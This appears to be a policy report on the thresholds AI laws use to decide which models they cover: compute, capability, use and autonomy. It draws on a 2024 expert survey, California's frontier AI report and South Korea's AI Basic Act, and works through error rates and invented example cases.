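| Indicator | First available | Who has the evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Days to weeks before training | The developer, and sometimes a cloud company | False figures can agree with each other |
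| Capability | Shortly before release | Anyone with enough access to the model | A low score proves little |
| Intended use | When the provider prepares to sell a product | The provider, mostly in public documents | Customers may do something else |
| Actual use | After release | Customers | There are too many customers to watch |
| Autonomy | When the provider sets a limit, and again whenever a user changes the settings | The product's provider and its customers | Settings can change in seconds |

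A broad legal principle may need evidence of every kind in the table, some of which appears only after release.

### What experts thought in 2024

The largest survey of expert opinion on these choices comes from a project with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts, and 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. They rated 98 statements from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. These are the average scores for the statements most relevant to compute:

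| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should not be used alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risks | 1.20 |
| There should be different thresholds with different roles and measures | 1.13 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be based on training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be at least two tiers of compute threshold | 0.24 |
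| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The experts therefore preferred using compute as a first filter to using it to make the final decision, but without much enthusiasm. They disagreed most about the statement on whether to have compute thresholds at all. Respondents from companies slightly opposed using compute to select systems for scrutiny (an average of −0.17), while everyone else supported it (0.79). If a model crossed a compute threshold, the experts favoured further risk assessment (0.97) somewhat more than notifying the government (0.65).

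The strongest result in the table should be read with some caution because the full statement began "Since training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk", which gave respondents a reason to agree. The statement was also about unacceptable risk, which is a much more serious judgment than the EU's presumption that a model needs stricter duties. The statement about further scrutiny, which scored 0.68, is closer to what the laws do.

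The statement with the most support in the survey (1.56) was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, a requirement that favours compute. But the experts were much keener on checking models against thresholds before deployment (1.46) than before training (0.46), when compute is the only one of these indicators available.

The survey has limits that Schuett and colleagues acknowledge. It never asked directly whether thresholds were a suitable tool, so it may have led respondents to assume that they were. Only 116 people finished it. One of the respondents who agreed to be named, Lennart Heim, co-wrote both of the main papers defending compute thresholds. The same experts might also trust compute less today, because their answers mostly predate reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview of o1 only days before the survey opened, and DeepSeek's R1 came out three months after it closed.

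A separate public consultation with 45 participants had similar results. Of those who discussed compute, 26 wanted to combine it with other thresholds, three thought it sufficient alone and four strongly opposed it. Fourteen suggested thresholds based on how and how widely people use a system, and 11 mentioned autonomy.

OECD (2025) reports that some experts at a November 2024 meeting on the early results thought thresholds suit cases where risk rises sharply above a certain value. Scaling laws show loss falling smoothly as compute increases, so a typical model does not change abruptly at 10^25 or 10^26. These figures are therefore easier to defend for choosing which models to examine than as points where danger begins.

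### California's advice

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" because a law has to define whom it covers. It advises lawmakers to decide first what a policy should achieve and then choose a threshold that fits. For example, a law meant to give early warning of powerful new models might use compute, while one meant to protect the public from a popular product might count its users.

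The report also recommends letting officials update a threshold's number as technology and society change, and replace the measure itself if it stops working. Early choices need particular care because they can shape both the technology and its regulation for years. California followed only part of this advice, because only the legislature can act on SB 53's annual review.

Bommasani and colleagues also want companies and users to report harmful incidents after release. These reports come too late to prevent the first accident, but they can reveal dangers that neither compute nor testing revealed. They can also show whether a threshold is misplaced. If most serious incidents involved models below 10^26 operations, California would have good reason to change its test.

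### South Korea's two classes

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the clearest example of a law that regulates powerful models and sensitive uses separately. The law firm ZwillGen describes three sets of rules in the Act: transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety duties for frontier models, and broader duties for high-impact uses.

The safety duties start at 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The operator of such a system may have to manage its risks throughout its life, protect users and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American companies, adds two criteria: the system uses state-of-the-art technology, and it could have a broad impact on fundamental rights. This most naturally means that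 a system must meet all three.

High-impact status depends on how a system is used, regardless of its compute. Firstpost reports that the fields include nuclear safety, drinking water, transport, healthcare and credit checks, and the Act also names hiring. Operators must ensure human oversight, have a risk management plan, keep records and be able to explain the system's results. A company unsure whether its system qualifies can ask the ministry, which generally answers within 30 days and can extend that once by another 30. In the EU, providers mostly have to judge this for themselves.

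South Korean officials called the country's safety duties for frontier AI a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). That is true only among individual countries, since the EU's duties for systemic-risk models had applied since August 2025.

It isn't clear whether the safety duties apply to any model yet. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4 both exceed 10^26, and other leading models of 2026 probably do too. These models use state-of-the-art technology by any ordinary definition, so whether the duties apply may depend on the third criterion. A chatbot with millions of users could plausibly have a broad impact on fundamental rights, but the ministry doesn't appear to have publicly placed any model in the class. The ministry has little reason to hurry, since it is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except where AI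 causes serious harm such as a death.

The other class, high-impact AI, already applies to far more companies and has caused more confusion. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that businesses were still worried about its criteria six months after the law took effect. In November, 김's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026) reported criticism that it was unclear who owed which duties. The Act has classes for powerful models and sensitive uses but none for autonomy, and critics also said it lacked adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system causes an accident by acting on its own.

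In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the American technology think tank ITIF criticized the law's design before it took effect. ITIF called the compute threshold blunt and said the law's broad definitions would cover ordinary tools. It wanted regulators to assess how well systems perform instead of requiring reports on process. The later confusion about high-impact AI supports the point about definitions. The complaint about compute is harder to assess while the threshold may not apply to anyone.

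### Adding conditions or adding routes

South Korea requires a model to meet other conditions in addition to its compute threshold. In the EU, a model can be covered either by reaching the compute threshold or by being designated by the Commission. Adding conditions reduces false alarms but increases the number of dangerous models missed, and adding alternative routes has the opposite effect.

Suppose two tests miss shares m₁ and m₂ of dangerous models and wrongly flag shares f₁ and f₂ of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the results are:

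- If either test is enough, the law misses m₁ × m₂ and wrongly flags f₁ + f₂ − f₁ × f₂.
- If a model must fail both tests, the law misses m₁ + m₂ − m₁ × m₂ and wrongly flags f₁ × f₂.

Imagine 100 models, of which ten are dangerous. A compute threshold misses 30% of the dangerous ones and flags 20% of the harmless ones. Capability tests miss 20% and flag 10%. The average results would be:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Models to test |
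|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 3 | 18 | 0 |
| Tests alone | 2 | 9 | 100 |
| Both: test only models above the threshold | 4.4 | 1.8 | 25 |
| Either: also test every model below the threshold | 0.6 | 25.2 | 75 |

Requiring both indicators removes nearly all the false alarms with only 25 tests, but misses almost half of the dangerous models. Accepting either indicator catches nearly all of them, but it takes 75 tests and imposes strict duties on 25 harmless models.

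A scientific panel could make the second route cheaper by choosing which models to test. Suppose it used complaints and surprisingly good scores to pick ten of the 75 models below the threshold, including two of the three dangerous ones. Testing those ten would reduce the number of dangerous models missed from 3 to 1.4 on average. In practice, though, errors are rarely independent. A small model from an unknown developer might fall below the threshold and also escape the panel's notice.

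### Four invented cases

The table below applies each test to four invented models. The broad principle covers any model that could foreseeably contribute to serious and widespread harm, and the autonomy test covers any agent that may take more than 1,000 actions without approval.

| Test | In-house model, 3 × 10^26 | Strong open model, 2 × 10^24 | Model used in hiring, 5 × 10^24 | Agent that acts thousands of times without approval, 4 × 10^24 |
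|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 (EU) | Above the line, but the law may not apply to internal use | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Compute above 10^26 (California and South Korea) | Covered in California, probably not in South Korea | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Panel and officials | Covered only if the Act applies | Covered if tests show dangerous abilities, probably after release | Probably not covered | Possibly covered, since autonomy and tools count |
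| Broad principle | Covered if serious harm is foreseeable | Covered if serious harm is foreseeable | Depends on whether widespread discrimination counts | Depends on what the agent can do |
| Listed use | Not covered | Not covered until someone sells it for a listed use | Covered | Not covered unless its task is listed |
| Autonomy | Covered if it works unattended for long enough | Not covered until someone builds an agent with it | Not covered | Covered |

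South Korea's law probably wouldn't cover the in-house model. Cooley notes that the law applies to foreign systems that affect users or markets in South Korea, and a model used only internally in California may affect neither.

A compute threshold identifies the in-house model before training but misses the other three. A list of high-risk uses covers the hiring model without anyone having to decide whether it is powerful, but in the EU the duties for those uses don't apply until December 2027. The autonomy test is the only one certain to cover the agent, but it would also cover an agent that only organizes a photo collection.

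Open models remain the most difficult case, because designating a model as high-risk can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Requiring a capability test before any open release would mostly solve this problem. But it would also impose costs on many university groups and small companies whose models are harmless, unless the requirement applied only above a lower compute threshold, say 10^24 FLOP.

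A law that used all these tests would cover each of the four in some circumstances, but many more companies would have to find out whether it covered them. Calculating training compute takes minutes, but deciding whether a product has a listed use, could foreseeably cause serious harm or exceeds an autonomy limit may take a lawyer and an engineer several days. If that work cost €10,000 per company, 2,000 companies would spend €20 million, including those that turned out to have no duties.

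Covered companies could also face overlapping demands. A developer that sold a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP as an unsupervised recruitment agent would meet the tests for compute, use and autonomy at once. It might have to write three risk assessments for three authorities, each with its own definition of a serious incident. Lawmakers could let one assessment count for all three, but the authorities would first have to agree on its contents.
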